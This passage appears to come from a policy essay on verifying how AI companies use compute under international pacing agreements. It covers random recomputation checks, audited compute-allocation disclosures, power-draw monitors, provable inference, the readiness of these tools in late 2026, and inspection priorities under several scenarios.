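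This reply shows only that the problem is delayed, because better algorithms will eventually make the larger run feasible too. It also doesn't apply to capabilities that smaller models already have. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 has built working attacks on the Firefox browser, and no limit on future training can remove that capability. Nesov's point seems right for capabilities that no model has reached yet, but nobody can say in advance how much compute they will take. That uncertainty is a reason to set the monitoring threshold low at the start, as the MIRI draft does.

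### From where chips are to what they do

If an agreement restricts only training, inspectors can leave a data centre alone once they are sure that it only runs existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that restricting training is no longer enough if an existing model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. They expect that governments would then also have to control inference, and that those controls would be more invasive.

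A shift towards inference makes inspection harder because the same chips can answer customers' questions, write training data for the next model and run research agents at different times of day. Inspectors could not tell these uses apart by the address or the electricity bill. They would have to know which model is running, for whom, and how much computing power each task uses. Inspectors who approved a model at one token budget would still know little about what it could do with a much larger one.

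Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of the process generating answers, as it would for a customer. An inspector who saw only that activity could not easily tell whether the developer was using the answers to improve the model.

One way to check what chips are doing is to repeat a small part of their work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system:

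1. Devices called network taps record the data going in and out of the computers.
2. The operator commits to those records, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The inspectors choose some of the records at random.
4. Machines with no outside connection run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the results.

A match shows that the approved model produced the output. The system can also distinguish inference from training and show whether the operator ran only approved models. Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of finding at least one false record. If one record in a thousand is false, about 4,600 checks give a 99% chance of finding one, whether the data centre has produced a million records or a trillion.

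Better algorithms also increase the number of checks inspectors need to make. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 7.9% of the chips could do 10^26 FLOP in a year. If each chip produces the same number of records, inspectors need about 56 checks to have a 99% chance of noticing that much undeclared work. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, then after two years 0.22% of the chips could reach the same capability, and inspectors would need about 2,100 checks. This is still very little work for a computer. The difficulty is installing a trustworthy system at every site, so the number of sites matters far more than the number of chips at each one.

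### Verified disclosure of how companies use compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes starting with regular reports from each frontier developer on how much of its compute goes to AI research and development, safety research and outside customers. To verify these reports, independent auditors, ideally with government support, would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others.

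Lifland argues that almost every proposal for pacing needs these reports, except switching the chips off altogether. The clearest example is a cap on research compute, such as 10% of a company's total. The reports are also needed for a rule that new models must wait before they help with research, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, because auditors have to distinguish internal work from customers' work and account for all the chips. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs a way to stop a company that hasn't adopted them and to check that it has stopped.

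The reports would help governments slow research as well as large training runs. If a government delays training but lets research continue, unused improvements accumulate. Lifland calls this a software overhang. If research makes training six times as efficient each year, the first run after a one-year delay would be as effective as a run six times its size would have been before the delay. Rivals might also steal the improvements during the delay.

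The audits would have to be precise. If a company has a million H100 equivalents, a 10% cap leaves it 100,000 for research, enough for a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. An audit error of one percentage point would misclassify 10,000 chips, which could complete such a run in under ten months. A cap can therefore slow a large company considerably, but it can't guarantee that the company never trains a particular model.

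*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference, give too little information to rule out secret development. This is a good reason not to rely on the published percentages alone, but it is a weaker objection to the audits, because auditors could base the percentages on records of individual jobs. Companies might agree to publish a few totals if only the auditors saw those records.

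Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments. The proposal also assumes that auditors can find all of a company's chips, which is easier with three American companies that rent from well-known suppliers than with a dozen companies in several countries.

### How ready the tools are

In late 2026, governments could not yet rely on automatic monitoring. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, making an agreement much cheaper, since a month's shutdown would cost Anthropic alone more than $5 billion in revenue. Because current remote monitoring probably has security flaws, *Article VII*, the article on chip use in MIRI's treaty, likewise expects inspectors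 to stay on site continuously or owners to switch their chips off until the technology matures.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who can see company data, question employees and examine the hardware could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible for a frontier run in a large data centre, because such a run involves many employees and occupies thousands of chips for weeks. It is much less convincing for a limit on inference, because inspectors can't tell by looking at a rack which model it is running or why. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the agreement would restrict training or inference.

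Several of the tools have reached the testing stage:

| Tool | What it would check | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputation | Whether recorded outputs came from the declared model | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200 chips |
| Electrical monitoring | Whether a chip's power use fits its declared work | Successful experiment, with a clean reference recording |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model produced a response | Research system from Anthropic and outside partners |
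| Inspectors on site | Hardware, records and staff accounts | Usable now, but expensive at many sites |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed, run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools that monitor racks of H100s. The team publishes its results even when the tools fail. Rival governments would need this kind of evidence, since neither could rely on a builder's claim that its own system worked.

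*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that measures the electric current flowing into a chip and compares it with a recording of the declared work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors together. The greater weakness is that the method needs a trustworthy recording, so somebody has to supervise the chip while making it.

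Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify pacing requirements. They would suit a rule that only approved models may serve customers. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would still need to account for chips that produce no responses for customers.

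The field is growing but still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers doing the work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by people from both countries, argues that verification could help the two governments cooperate on a wider range of risks.

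### Priorities under each scenario

The scenarios differ in which of these checks matters most.

| Scenario | First priority | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling continues | The few sites large enough for the biggest runs | Smaller sites reach today's frontier |
| Returns shrink | Research as well as chips | More developers to inspect |
| Money or chips run short | Sales and transfers of chips | Frequent changes of owner |
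| Inference for customers | Which models run, and with how much compute | Many companies running the same models |
| Secret AI-run research | How each leader divides its compute | Evidence that only insiders can see |

If scaling continues, the newest frontier runs will be hard for inspectors to miss. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, the largest run would use the equivalent of about 31 million H100s, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a handful of sites if an agreement only slows the frontier. To hold capability at a fixed level, they would also have to check much smaller sites as the monitoring threshold falls.

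If returns to scale shrink, 8 to 15 developers might be within a year of the frontier, and the leaders' data centres would stand out less. If each of 15 developers inspected the other 14, they would need 210 sets of inspections, so a shared agency would be almost unavoidable. Better algorithms would also account for more of the remaining progress, so inspectors would have more reason to monitor research.

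A shortage reduces the number of active developers but may scatter their chips. Suppose a bankrupt company sells a million H100 equivalents in lots of 1,000. Inspectors would then have to track a thousand owners instead of one. Each lot is below the threshold for a 10^26 FLOP capability today but would be well above it after two years of sixfold progress. Plan A's rule that buyers need permission to resell would be especially useful here, provided it was in force before the bankruptcy.

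When developers spend mostly on inference for customers, inspectors can start with the large cloud companies, which have most of the chips. Inspectors can't practically check everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Plan A would therefore ban training new open-weight models after 2030, but models published before then would remain available.

Secret AI-run research involves the fewest companies and requires the closest inspection. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than half in that time. Auditors would need permanent access and continuous records, because a review that began after a warning sign might finish too late to matter.
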